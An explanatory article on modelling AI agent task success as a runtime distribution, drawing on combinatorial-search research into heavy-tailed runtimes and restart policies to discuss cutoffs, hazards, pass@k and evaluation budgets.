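# Modeling AI agent task success as a runtime distribution with restarts

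## What does it mean to treat an agent's success as a runtime distribution?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads a task, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and repeats until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. The model's output is partly random, so runs on the same task can differ. One run may reach a solution in minutes, another may take hours, and another may never reach one. Most evaluations reduce this variation to a success rate, the share of runs that ended in a correct answer. A runtime distribution also captures timing, by giving the probability that a particular agent solves a particular task within any given budget.

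The method comes from combinatorial search, the branch of computer science that deals with logic puzzles, timetables and other problems with very many candidate solutions. Programs for such problems often make random choices. In the 1990s researchers began recording how long each of many runs on the same problem took, and working out when a program should give up and start again. The same questions matter for language-model agents when estimating what a solved task costs or how far an attacker with a fixed budget would get, and when ranking agents that had different numbers of tries.

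A success rate means little unless we know how much computation the agent was allowed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with much higher limits on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than evaluators usually set. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. A score of "40 percent solved" is therefore one point on a curve of success rate against token limit, and the curve may be rising steeply or flat at that point.

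### Reading one curve

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times on one task, with a spending limit of $5 per run. Each run, called an *attempt*, begins from the task's starting state, with no files or notes from earlier runs. Twenty attempts reach a correct solution within the first dollar, 16 more within the second, 4 within the third, and none after that. The evaluator reports a success rate of 40 percent. With a limit of $1, the same agent would have scored 20 percent.

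The *runtime* of an attempt is how much of a resource, such as tokens, model calls, dollars or hours, it has used when it first reaches a correct solution. An attempt that would never reach one has an infinite runtime. The runtime distribution, F(t), is the probability that a single attempt solves the task using at most t of that resource. In the example, the estimates are F($1) = 0.20, F($2) = 0.36 and F($3) = 0.40, and F then stays at 0.40 up to $5.

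The *hazard* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in the next unit of runtime, given that it has not succeeded yet. In the first dollar, 20 of 100 attempts succeed, so the hazard is 0.20. In the second, 16 of the remaining 80 succeed, so it is still 0.20. In the third, 4 of the remaining 64 succeed, and it drops to about 0.06. While the hazard stays constant, an attempt that has already spent a dollar has the same prospects as a fresh one. Once the hazard falls, starting a fresh attempt begins to look better than continuing the old one.

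The $5 limit is a *cutoff*, the amount of resource after which the evaluator abandons an unfinished attempt. To *restart* is to abandon an attempt and begin a new one from the clean starting state. A *restart policy* is the rule for when to restart, which can use a fixed cutoff, a schedule of cutoffs or signals from the run itself. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025), a theoretical paper on stopping and restarting randomized algorithms, assumes that starting a run uses no resources and that each run is independent of earlier ones. When an agent restarts, reading the task again counts toward the new attempt's runtime, so F(t) already includes it. F(t) does not include the resources used to rebuild the test machine, which have to be added separately.

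Suppose that, of the 60 unsolved attempts in the example, 25 submitted a wrong answer and ended, while the other 35 were still working at $5. If the task allows only one submission, the 25 have an infinite runtime. Some of the other 35 might have succeeded at $6. Statisticians call those 35 records *censored*, because we know only that the attempts had not succeeded by $5. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) illustrates both kinds of failure with three responses from one small model to a competition problem that asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response finished with the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another finished with the wrong answer, 353, after 3,032. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the cap of 4,096. Jiang and colleagues calculate their hazards among responses that are still running, whereas the hazard of a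 runtime distribution also includes attempts that ended in a wrong answer in the denominator. The two hazards can differ a good deal for an agent that often gives up early.

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and all have the cutoff c, then on a single task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − F(c))^k.

If F($5) = 0.40, two independent attempts capped at $5 each have a 0.64 probability of producing at least one success. Together they can cost up to $10, so a pass@k figure should be reported with its *retry budget*, the total resource or number of attempts that the evaluator allowed for the task.

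### Las Vegas algorithms and the need for a verifier

The classical theory concerns algorithms that are never wrong but take a random amount of time. Babai (1979), in *Monte-Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing*, proposed the name "Las Vegas" for them to distinguish them from Monte Carlo algorithms, whose answers can be false. Babai's example of a Monte Carlo algorithm was a well-known test for prime numbers, whose output gives no way to check that a number it declares prime really is prime. Babai defined a Las Vegas algorithm as one that returns either the correct answer or a question mark, and returns the question mark less than half the time. The chance that all t repetitions return question marks is therefore below 2⁻ᵗ.

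In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, which first appeared at a 1998 conference, Hoos and Stützle (2013) adapted the idea to search programs. Any solution such a program returns is valid, and its runtime on a given problem is a random variable. They classify these programs by the long-run behavior of F(t). For a complete program, F(t) reaches 1 by some finite time. For an approximately complete one, it approaches 1 as the runtime grows, and for an essentially incomplete one, it can level off below 1. From outside, an agent with a cap looks like Babai's version, with "unsolved at the cap" in place of the question mark. Its category in Hoos and Stützle's scheme is harder to know, because a curve that has gone flat at $20 might rise again at $200.

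Hoos and Stützle also made the case for recording the whole curve. If a program's runtime has a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 100 seconds, the mean alone guarantees a 99 percent chance of a solution only after 10,000 seconds. Using the standard deviation as well lowers that to 1,100 seconds. If the runtimes are known to follow an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard, 460 seconds is enough. *Evaluating Randomized Algorithms*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that failed runs make averages even less useful. If the average excludes them, a program that guesses once and quits scores best. If it counts them as infinite, every program that ever fails has an infinite mean. The median can also mislead, because it favours a slow program that solves the problem 51 percent of the time over a fast one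 that solves it 49 percent of the time.

Treating success as a runtime distribution requires knowing when a solution is correct. *Stochastic local search* programs improve a candidate solution by small, partly random changes, and the draft textbook chapter *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms* counts them as Las Vegas algorithms only if they check each solution before returning it. For a logic puzzle, the check is quick and exact. An agent needs a *verifier* to determine whether an attempt has succeeded. This could be a test suite or, in a hacking exercise, a check for a secret string (a "flag") that the agent can obtain only by breaking in. An agent that announces it has finished without such a check is a Monte Carlo algorithm, and running it more often produces more wrong answers along with the right ones.

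Real verifiers make mistakes, which changes what restarts can achieve. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, rebuilt the test environments for 304 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to Python projects. The benchmark's reference solutions passed the hidden tests on 293 of them. On the other 11, an agent that reproduced the reference solution exactly would never be counted as solving the task.

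### Three clocks

The length of an agent's task can be measured in at least three ways. F(t) uses the resource spent until the agent first reaches a correct state. Invoices usually reflect the resource spent until the agent submits. Headlines about AI progress often use the time a human would need for the task.

An agent can reach a correct state long before it submits. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's changes to the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version, without showing the agent the results. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the open model Qwen3-Coder first had a correct fix at a median of step 30 and stopped at a median of step 48. For Laguna-XS.2, another open model, the medians were 38 and 95. Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, first had a correct fix at a median of step 9 and then worked for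 a median of 10 more steps. In most of these extra steps, the agents ran tests or reread code. But 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the model and benchmark, ended with a broken one. Such a run has a finite runtime if we measure to the first correct state, but counts as a failure if we measure to submission.

The verifier determines which measure of runtime sets the cost of an attempt. If the verifier can check the work after every step, as with a captured flag, the attempt can end at the first correct state. If the agent never sees the tests, as in the experiments by Cim and colleagues, it has to judge for itself when to stop, and any extra work it does because it is unsure adds to the cost. The scoring rule also matters. McFadyen and colleagues let their agents submit many times and gave credit if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first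 or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

The unit used to measure runtime affects the distribution. *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms* recommends counting operations instead of seconds, because seconds depend on the machine, and in simple local search each step takes about the same amount of computation. An agent's steps are less uniform, because the model rereads a growing record of its work at each one. Cim and colleagues found that this record grew by a median of 28 to 78 percent between the first correct fix and the end of the run, across two models and two benchmarks. The distribution can therefore have a different shape in steps than in dollars, and a cutoff chosen in one unit may be a poor choice in the other.

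*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluator METR, defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve puts the agent's chance of success at one half. METR describes this as a measure of a task's difficulty, not of the agent's working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR does not publish their exact times because these vary greatly with the provider and set-up. The time-horizon curve falls as tasks take humans longer, whereas F(t) follows a single task and never falls as the agent runs longer.

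### One task or a whole benchmark

Many published curves of success against budget are averages over tasks. McFadyen and colleagues represent each attempt as a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the token count where it first succeeds, then average the steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, includes similar plots for two hacking benchmarks. One model's curve passed 50 percent on Intercode with only 125,000 tokens, while another model's curve on Cybench barely moved as its budget grew.

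An average success rate cannot distinguish an agent with a 40 percent chance of solving each task from one that always solves 40 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 40 percent, but a second attempt raises the first agent's score to 64 percent and leaves the other's unchanged. Real agents seem to fall in between. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so an agent with a true success probability of 0.9 on a task would appear to "always" succeed about half the time.

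Averaging across tasks can also create a pattern that exists on no single task. Hoos and Stützle ran a search program 1,000 times on each of 100 random logic puzzles. On individual puzzles of this kind, the runtimes are close to exponential, so the hazard is constant and no cutoff is better than any other. Yet the averaged curve had an apparent best cutoff at about 750 steps. The program solves the easy puzzles early, and the runs that remain are mostly on hard ones, so the hazard of the average falls although no puzzle's own hazard does. An evaluator who adopted the 750-step cutoff would in effect give up on hard puzzles in favour of easy ones. The level at which an averaged curve flattens can also mislead. METR (2026) notes that a benchmark with a few broken or mislabelled tasks could saturate at 98 percent, regardless of the agent.

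### Two example agents

Two hypothetical agents attempting the same task illustrate the definitions. Agent A solves the task after spending $1 with probability 0.10, after spending $10 with probability 0.30, and otherwise never. Agent B solves it after spending $8 with probability 0.50, and otherwise never. Each attempt is capped at $20. A perfect verifier ends an attempt as soon as it succeeds, and an attempt that will never succeed keeps spending until the cutoff.

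Agent A's curve stays at zero up to $1, steps up to 0.10, stays there until $10, then steps up to 0.40 and remains level to the cap. Agent B's curve stays at zero up to $8, then steps up to 0.50 and remains there. Hoos and Stützle say that one algorithm dominates another if its curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. Neither agent dominates, because Agent A is ahead from $1 until just before $8, and Agent B is ahead from $8 onward. The curves of real solvers cross in the same way. In the textbook's example, a greedy search led until about 60 steps and levelled off at about 80 percent, while a variant with more random moves started slowly but solved the problem every time. With one attempt per task, Agent A would rank first in an evaluation with a $5 limit, and Agent B would rank first if the limit were $20.

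## What did combinatorial search discover about heavy-tailed runtimes?

Restarts can change which of two programs is better when their runtime distributions cross. Hoos and Stützle plotted these distributions for two programs on a single problem. The first program had the higher success probability for about 120 steps, but it levelled off at about 0.09, while the second program's kept rising toward 1. They showed that restarting the first program every 57 steps would make it about 24 percent faster than the second. A user who compared success rates only at one long cutoff would have discarded the first program, because without restarts it looks almost useless there.

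Researchers began studying whole runtime distributions because of a puzzle about difficulty, which *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (Gomes, Fernández and colleagues, 2005) recounts. In the early 1990s, researchers were working on graph colouring and *satisfiability* (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true). They found some problems that took extraordinarily long to solve, even though they had few constraints and should have been easy. Later work showed that renaming the variables often made such a problem easy, so the difficulty came from the combination of the problem and the order in which a particular program searched it.

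To study the variation that came from the program itself, researchers added random choices to the program and ran it many times on the same problem. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) reported in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* that the runtimes had *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of a run exceeding a given length falls more slowly than any exponential as that length increases. They believed they were the first to find such distributions in a purely computational setting.

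### Thousands of runs on one problem

*Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) gives the fullest account of these experiments. They used *backtracking* solvers, which give values to variables one at a time and, on reaching a contradiction, return to an earlier choice and try a different value. A scoring rule normally decides which variable comes next. Gomes and colleagues had the solver pick at random among variables with equal or nearly equal scores, so each run searched in a different order. The solver still kept track of what it had tried, so every run on a solvable problem would eventually have succeeded.

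The test problems included school timetables, sports schedules, deliveries by truck and aircraft, the design of small adding circuits, and Latin squares. A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column, and the solver had to complete a partly filled one. On an 11-by-11 grid with 30 percent of the cells filled in, half of 10,000 runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5 percent had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. As Gomes and colleagues added runs, the median quickly settled at 1, but the average never settled because a single very long run could outweigh all the earlier ones. On a school timetable, 80 percent of runs succeeded within 1,000 backtracks, while 5 percent were still unsolved after a million.

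These tails roughly follow a *power law*,

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α),

where X is the runtime, C is a constant and α, the *tail exponent*, measures how fast the tail falls. An exponential tail shrinks by a fixed factor each time a fixed amount is added to the runtime. A power-law tail shrinks by a fixed factor only each time the runtime doubles. If α is 0.5, runs that last 100 times longer are only 10 times rarer. The variance is infinite when α is below 2, and the mean is infinite too when α is 1 or less. Gomes and colleagues use "heavy tail" only for power laws with α below 2, which is narrower than the definition above.

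All eight estimates of α by Gomes and colleagues were below 1, ranging from 0.102 for allocating registers in a computer program to 0.670 for a delivery-planning problem. On the delivery problem, α was 0.360 for the solver Satz and 0.670 for Relsat, which analyses each contradiction to decide how far back to go. Relsat's better backtracking thinned the tail but did not remove it. Many runs hit a cap of a million backtracks, so Gomes and colleagues adapted a standard estimator to account for these censored runs. An α below 1 implies an infinite mean, but the true means are finite because a finite problem has a finite number of combinations to try. That number is so large that the power law still held over several orders of magnitude.

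Harder problems also had a surprising number of very short runs. When the solver scheduled a 14-team tournament, 70 percent of runs took more than 25,000 backtracks, but about 1 percent took fewer than 650. With 16 teams, the median run took more than 2 million backtracks, but about 1 percent finished within 10,000.

### What restarts gained

A restart cuts off the long runs and gives the solver another chance at a short one. Gomes and colleagues measured the effect on logistics.d, a large delivery-planning problem, by restarting the solver at different cutoffs:

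| Cutoff, in backtracks | Runs that succeed before the cutoff | Mean total backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff in the table, fewer than one run in a hundred succeeds. Raising the cutoff from 32 to 250 backtracks makes each failed run almost eight times as long but increases the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points. A cutoff of 4 is also poor, because almost no run can finish that quickly.

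Restarts cut the solution time for logistics.d from 108 minutes to an average of 95 seconds. Two circuit-design problems that the original solver had not solved in 24 hours took 165 seconds and 17 minutes with restarts. The time to find a 16-team schedule fell from more than 24 hours to 1.4 hours. A block-stacking problem whose runtimes showed no sign of a heavy tail improved less, from 30 minutes to 23.

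These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of restarts. The baseline was the original solver without randomness, which amounts to a single draw from the runtime distribution. Gomes and colleagues also chose their cutoffs using knowledge that a user facing a new problem would lack. Where they could, they first ran the solver 10,000 times on the same problem. For the hardest schedules, they had to use trial and error, starting from low cutoffs.

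### The cost of an early mistake

Gomes and colleagues explain both the long and the short runs with *critical variables*, a small group of choices that largely determine the rest. In a school timetable, these might be the classes that need the only laboratory. Once those classes have workable slots, the others are easy to schedule. A run is short if the scoring rule happens to select the critical variables first and the solver gives them good values.

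Now suppose the solver begins with less important classes and puts one of them in a slot that makes the laboratory timetable impossible. No contradiction appears yet, so the solver keeps placing classes. Many choices later it reaches a contradiction and changes its most recent choice, which was not the cause. When that fails, it changes the one before. The solver has to work through the combinations below the original mistake before it returns to that mistake. These combinations form a *barren subtree*, a part of the search that contains no solution. With b options at each of i levels, the subtree contains about bⁱ combinations.

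Later work described in the 2005 paper by Gomes and colleagues shows how few the critical choices can be. In practical problems with thousands of variables, setting a few dozen of the right ones is often enough for the solver to finish the rest quickly.

### A toy model of the tail

Chen, Gomes and Selman (2001), in *Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search*, derived heavy tails from abstract models of tree search. A simpler version needs only two numbers. Suppose each run makes one mistake, which creates a barren subtree i levels deep and costs bⁱ steps, with b greater than 1. Depth 0 stands for a run without a costly mistake, which takes one step. Deeper mistakes are rarer, and each additional level multiplies the probability by p, which is less than 1:

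P(depth = i) = (1 − p) · pⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2, …

A run costs at least bᵏ steps when its mistake is at least k levels deep. Adding up the probabilities from k onward gives

P(X ≥ bᵏ) = pᵏ.

To write this in terms of the runtime, set x = bᵏ, so that k = ln x / ln b. Then

P(X ≥ x) = p^(ln x / ln b) = x^(−α), with α = ln(1/p) / ln b.

This is a power law. It is exact when x is a power of b, and between those points the true tail is a step function that stays within a factor of p of the curve. Exponentially rare mistakes that lead to exponentially long runtimes therefore produce a power-law tail.

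The mean runtime is the sum of each cost times its probability:

E[X] = (1 − p) · (1 + pb + (pb)² + …).

The mean is (1 − p)/(1 − pb) if pb is less than 1, and infinite if pb is 1 or more (equivalently, if α ≤ 1). Each extra level multiplies the time a mistake takes by b and its probability by p, so when pb exceeds 1, the deepest mistakes contribute most to the mean.

With b = 4 and p = 0.5, α is 0.5. Half the runs finish in one step, but one in 1,024 takes more than a million, and the mean is infinite. Limiting the depth to 20 levels, as a finite problem would, reduces the mean to about a million steps. Restarting after every step reduces it to 2. A better scoring rule that lowered p to 0.2 would also reduce the mean to 4 steps without restarts, although the variance would remain infinite.

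The 2005 study by Gomes and colleagues tested a model of this kind by recording the depths of the subtrees without solutions that a solver searched. On one random problem with 20 variables, each additional level of depth reduced the probability of such a subtree by about a third and increased the work of searching it 4.8-fold. Those rates predict α = 0.26, and the value measured from the runtimes was 0.27. On a second problem, the predicted value was 0.439 and the measured value was 0.443. Such close agreement is good evidence for the mechanism, at least for small random problems and a simple solver.

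In the same study, as the researchers added constraints, the depths stopped following an exponential distribution and the heavy tails disappeared, because nearly every run became long. With more efficient solvers, the heavy tails persisted on more tightly constrained problems. Some of the longest runs on the loosely constrained problems took longer than the longest runs on the harder ones. A barren subtree with few constraints contains few early contradictions, so the solver has to search more of it.

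Restarts can save time even when a typical run is long, if a few runs are very short. Cocco and Monasson, in *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions*, analysed random satisfiability problems with N variables and 3.5 conditions per variable. A typical run took about 2^(0.035N) steps, but with a probability of about 2^(−0.011N), the solver's first set of choices was close enough to correct that it finished within N steps. Restarting after every N steps therefore takes about N · 2^(0.011N) steps in total. For 1,000 variables, these formulas give about 34 billion steps without restarts and 2 million with them. The number of steps with restarts still grows exponentially, but at about a third of the rate.

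### Local search and Market Split

Local search never has to exhaust a subtree, so it should not show this pattern, and it mostly does not. Gomes and colleagues ran the local-search program Walksat on a delivery-planning problem where backtracking solvers had heavy-tailed runtimes, and the tail of Walksat's runtimes fell off much faster than a power law. In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) ran another local-search program 300 times on each of 1,632 random satisfiability problems. Even with the best cutoff for each problem, chosen after the fact, restarts made the program only 1.39 times as fast on average. The corresponding factor for logistics.d was nearly 70.

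Local search can also have long tails, though milder ones. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) made 5,000 logically equivalent versions of a formula by adding redundant conditions, and averaged 100 runs on each. The averages closely followed a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the runtime follows a bell curve. Its tail falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law. In a longer paper, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) replaced the lognormal with a related family, the Johnson SB distributions, which approached the lognormal in their data. They also proved that restarting after some cutoff lowers the mean runtime for long-tailed distributions, though the gain may be small. Their data describe how difficulty varies between versions of a formula, so they do not establish that repeated runs on one version have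 a long tail.

Restarts can harm even backtracking solvers. In *Counting-Based Search*, Pesant, Quimper and Zanarini (2014) compared four scoring rules with and without restarts on eight kinds of problem. Restarts made every rule worse on Market Split, in which the solver must choose yes or no for each of 10(m − 1) variables so that m weighted sums all hit their targets exactly. Market Split instances with only four to six sums are already very hard. But on a staff-rostering problem, restarts enabled the rule that Pesant and colleagues favoured to solve every instance easily. Results on the other problems were mixed.

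Pesant and colleagues do not say why Market Split is different, but it may be because the problem has no small group of critical choices. Every variable appears in every sum, so an early lucky choice may settle very little, and a restart throws away the solver's progress through the combinations.

They also tried *limited discrepancy search*, which corrects early mistakes without starting over. It first follows the scoring rule everywhere, then tries the paths that depart from it once, then twice, and so on, so it revisits the first choices much sooner than ordinary backtracking. It solved every rostering instance very quickly but slowed the solver down on magic squares, where it repeated a lot of work for little benefit.

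### Robot motion planning

Early choices cause the same trouble in robotics. RRT, a common method for planning a robot's movements, grows a branching tree of reachable positions from the robot's current position by sampling at random. Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025), in *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts*, simulated a small block that had to turn to fit through a hole in a wall. The search can finish almost at once after a good early sample near the hole, but it can take extremely long if the early samples there have the wrong orientation.

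A single run failed to find a path within 3,000 seconds in 33 of 100 trials. Running 12 independent copies in parallel until one succeeded always worked but took 117 seconds on average. On the same 12 processor threads, five strategies that restarted runs, or paused some and resumed them later, averaged between 15 and 25 seconds. These strategies mixed short runs with long ones, so they didn't require a good cutoff to be chosen in advance. Parallel copies alone help less because each copy starts only once. If a run has a 1 percent chance of succeeding quickly, there is about a 52 percent chance that none of 64 copies will.

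Amato and colleagues also tested a case where they expected restarts to lose. In a two-dimensional maze, which they solved with a different planner, runtimes varied little and no run could succeed within the first few seconds. The parallel copies took 125 seconds on average, and the five other strategies took 165 to 319. Restarts worked well when the solution was a simple movement with few parts, but badly when it was long and complicated. When the type of problem is unknown, Amato and colleagues suggest letting one thread run without interruption and using restarts on the rest.

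### A possible counterpart in agents

None of these experiments involved a language model, so extending the mechanism to agents is a hypothesis. For example, a coding agent repairing a failing program might decide early on that the fault is in the code that reads the input, when it is actually in the code that stores old results.

Some parts of the mechanism carry over to AI agents. An agent's diagnosis of a bug resembles a critical variable, because the repair may take only a few steps once the agent looks in the right place. Evidence against a wrong diagnosis may also arrive late. The agent might respond to each failed test by adjusting its latest edit, much as a solver changes its most recent choice first. It also rereads its earlier reasoning at every step, which could make the original diagnosis harder to drop.

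A restart helps only if the new attempt has a reasonable chance of starting differently. Gomes and colleagues built this variation into their solvers, whereas an agent's variation depends on how the model samples its output. If the model makes the same wrong diagnosis every time, restarting repeats the mistake. A task that needs many correct steps in a row may be more like the maze, where short attempts only waste resources.

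The least certain part of the analogy is the assumption that wasted time grows exponentially with the depth of a mistake. A backtracking solver must search all of a subtree that has no solution, while an agent can abandon a bad plan at any point. If each additional level of a mistaken plan adds a fixed time c instead of multiplying the time by b, the toy model gives P(X > x) ≈ p^(x/c), an exponential tail with a roughly constant hazard, and restarts gain almost nothing. If the agent sometimes never abandons the bad plan, F(t) levels off below 1 and the hazard eventually falls to zero. Restarts would then help even though the successful runs have no power-law tail.

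## When does restarting help, and where should the cutoff be?

A shorter cutoff reduces the time lost to failed attempts, but it also stops more attempts that were about to succeed. Anyone who knows the runtime distribution can calculate the cutoff that best balances these two effects.

### The expected cost under a fixed cutoff

Let T be the runtime of one attempt, and suppose we abandon every attempt that has not succeeded by the time it has used t. An attempt then costs T if it succeeds in time and t if it does not, which is min(T, t), the smaller of the two. It succeeds with probability F(t). Write M(t) for the expected cost per solve, with failed attempts included. We pay for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − F(t) we are back where we started, with the same expected cost still ahead:

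M(t) = E[min(T, t)] + (1 − F(t)) · M(t).

Solving for M(t) gives

M(t) = E[min(T, t)] / F(t).

The numerator is the area between F and the line at 1, from zero to the cutoff, so you can read both parts of the formula off a plot of F. In *First Passage Under Restart*, Pal and Reuveni (2016) derive a general version in which the cutoff may be random.

Agent A, one of the two hypothetical agents introduced earlier, solves its task after spending $1 with probability 0.10, after spending $10 with probability 0.30, and otherwise never. With a cutoff of $10, one attempt in ten costs $1 and the rest cost $10, for an average of $9.10. Dividing by the success probability of 0.40 gives $22.75 per solve. Other cutoffs work out as follows:

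| Cutoff | Average cost of an attempt | Probability of success | Expected cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.00 | 0.10 | $10.00 |
| $9 | $8.20 | 0.10 | $82.00 |
| $10 | $9.10 | 0.40 | $22.75 |
| $20 | $15.10 | 0.40 | $37.75 |

The cheapest policy abandons 90 percent of attempts, all before the agent can reach its more likely solution at $10. The most expensive policy in the table stops at $9, just before that solution. When an agent's success curve rises in steps, only the cutoffs right at a step are worth considering, because a later cutoff adds cost without adding successes until the next step.

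The formula assumes that a failing attempt runs until the cutoff. If some attempts stop early with a wrong answer, the numerator becomes the actual average runtime per attempt, and the expected runtime per solve falls.

### Why a single cutoff is enough

A restart policy could use a different cutoff for every attempt, say $1, then $10, then $1 again. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that some fixed cutoff is at least as good as any such schedule if the distribution is known, the attempts are independent and the budget is unlimited. That cutoff may be infinite, which means never restarting.

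Amato and colleagues give the intuition for why the best cutoff stays the same after a failed attempt. If we already know the distribution, the failure gives us no new information, so we face the same choice before the second attempt as before the first.

A short proof makes this exact. Let M* be the lowest value of M(t) over all cutoffs. Since M(t) is never below M*, an attempt with cutoff t takes at least M* · F(t) on average. Take any sequence of cutoffs that is certain to succeed eventually. Its expected runtime is the sum, over all attempts, of the probability of reaching that attempt times its average runtime. This is at least M* times the sum of the probabilities that the first success comes on each attempt. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the expected runtime is at least M*.

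A random cutoff does no better than the best fixed cutoff. Pal and Reuveni show that the expected cost with a random cutoff is a weighted average of the expected costs with fixed cutoffs, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

Each of the three conditions matters. If we do not know the distribution, repeated failures at a $1 cutoff are evidence that the agent needs longer. If attempts share a cause of failure, such as a wrong diagnosis that the model makes every time, the second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. And if the budget is limited, the best cutoff may be different for the last few dollars than for the first few.

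### Rising and falling hazards

Turned upside down, the cost formula gives the number of successes per dollar, F(t)/E[min(T, t)]. This equals an average of the hazard up to the cutoff:

1/M(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u)(1 − F(u)) du / ∫₀ᵗ (1 − F(u)) du,

where h(u) is the hazard per dollar after spending u, and the weight 1 − F(u) is the probability that the attempt is still unsolved at that point. To find the cheapest cutoff, we look for the stretch from the start of an attempt that has the highest average hazard.

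If the hazard is constant, every stretch has the same average hazard and restarts make no difference. *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) shows that only the exponential distribution has this property. If the hazard falls throughout, a shorter stretch always has a higher average, so restarts help. If it rises throughout, stopping early discards the most productive part of the attempt. For example, if the runtime is equally likely to be any amount up to $10, an uninterrupted attempt costs $5 on average, while a cutoff at $5 raises the average cost per solve to $7.50.

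In the earlier example of 100 attempts, the hazard was flat at 0.20 in each of the first two dollars, then fell to about 0.06 in the third. Suppose that every dollar an attempt starts is charged in full and that unsuccessful attempts run until the cutoff. A $1 cutoff then costs $5 per solve, and so does a $2 cutoff, because the hazard is the same in both dollars. A $3 cutoff costs $6.10 per solve, and the original $5 limit costs $9.10.

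An agent's hazard will often rise before it falls. Early on, the agent is still reading the task and cannot have solved it. Later, a growing share of the unsolved attempts have gone wrong. Eliazar and Reuveni work through a distribution with this shape, where the probability of being unsolved after time t is 1/(1 + t²). With t in hours, the hazard rises for the first hour and then falls, and the mean runtime without restarts is 1.57 hours. A half-hour cutoff would increase the expected time to 2.32 hours, and a one-hour cutoff would leave it unchanged. The best cutoff, at about 2.33 hours, lowers it to 1.38 hours.

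They also give a rule for the best cutoff when it lies between the two extremes. At that cutoff, the expected time per solve equals one divided by the current hazard. Continuing a run raises the average solve rate while the current hazard is above that average, and lowers it once the hazard drops below. The best cutoff therefore comes well after the hazard has peaked. In the example, the hazard peaks at one hour and the best cutoff is more than an hour later.

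### Why a heavy tail is not required

Restarts can help even when the runtime distribution lacks the heavy tails that first drew attention to them. A simpler criterion comes from stochastic resetting, a branch of physics that studies random processes that are repeatedly returned to their starting point. If the standard deviation of the runtime is larger than its mean, restarting at some fixed cutoff lowers the expected total runtime.

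The reason is the inspection paradox, which *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) connects to restarts. Suppose 90 percent of attempts take 1 hour and 10 percent take 21 hours. The mean is 3 hours and the standard deviation is 6. If we run attempts one after another and check at a random moment, we have a 70 percent chance of finding a 21-hour attempt, because those attempts take up 70 percent of the time. On average, the attempt we find has 7.5 hours left, whereas a fresh one would take 3. A one-hour cutoff reduces the expected time per solve from 3 hours to 1.11. No attempt in this example lasts longer than 21 hours, so the distribution has no heavy tail.

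For a runtime with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average time left at a random moment is (μ² + σ²)/(2μ), which exceeds μ exactly when σ does. If the average time left exceeds μ, the expected time left must exceed μ at some point in an attempt, and restarting at that point helps. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) cites a proof by van Moorsel and Wolter that, when μ is finite, restarts help only if such a point exists.

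The standard-deviation criterion is sufficient but not necessary. If the slow attempts in the example took 4 hours instead of 21, the mean would be 1.3 hours and the standard deviation 0.9 hours, yet a one-hour cutoff would still reduce the expected time to 1.11 hours. When the standard deviation is below the mean, *Mean-performance of Sharp Restart II* (2021) shows only that some cutoffs increase the expected time, so others may still reduce it.

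Under Lorenz's even simpler test, restarts help if the median runtime is less than half the mean. Half of all attempts succeed by the median, so a cutoff there requires two attempts on average. Each attempt lasts at most the median, so the expected total runtime is at most twice the median, which is less than the mean.

Lorenz also notes that some light-tailed distributions benefit from restarts and that some heavy-tailed ones fail van Moorsel and Wolter's condition. The heavy-tailed exceptions seem rare, since Lorenz and Wörz knew of no named continuous distribution with a long tail that their proof doesn't cover.

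Lorenz proved that for every lognormal runtime distribution, there is a cutoff at which restarting helps. But the gain is marginal when the standard deviation of the log runtime is below about 0.8, and he recommends restarts only above that value. A lognormal's standard deviation exceeds its mean when this parameter is above 0.83, so for lognormals the physicists' criterion begins to hold at about the point where restarts become worth using.

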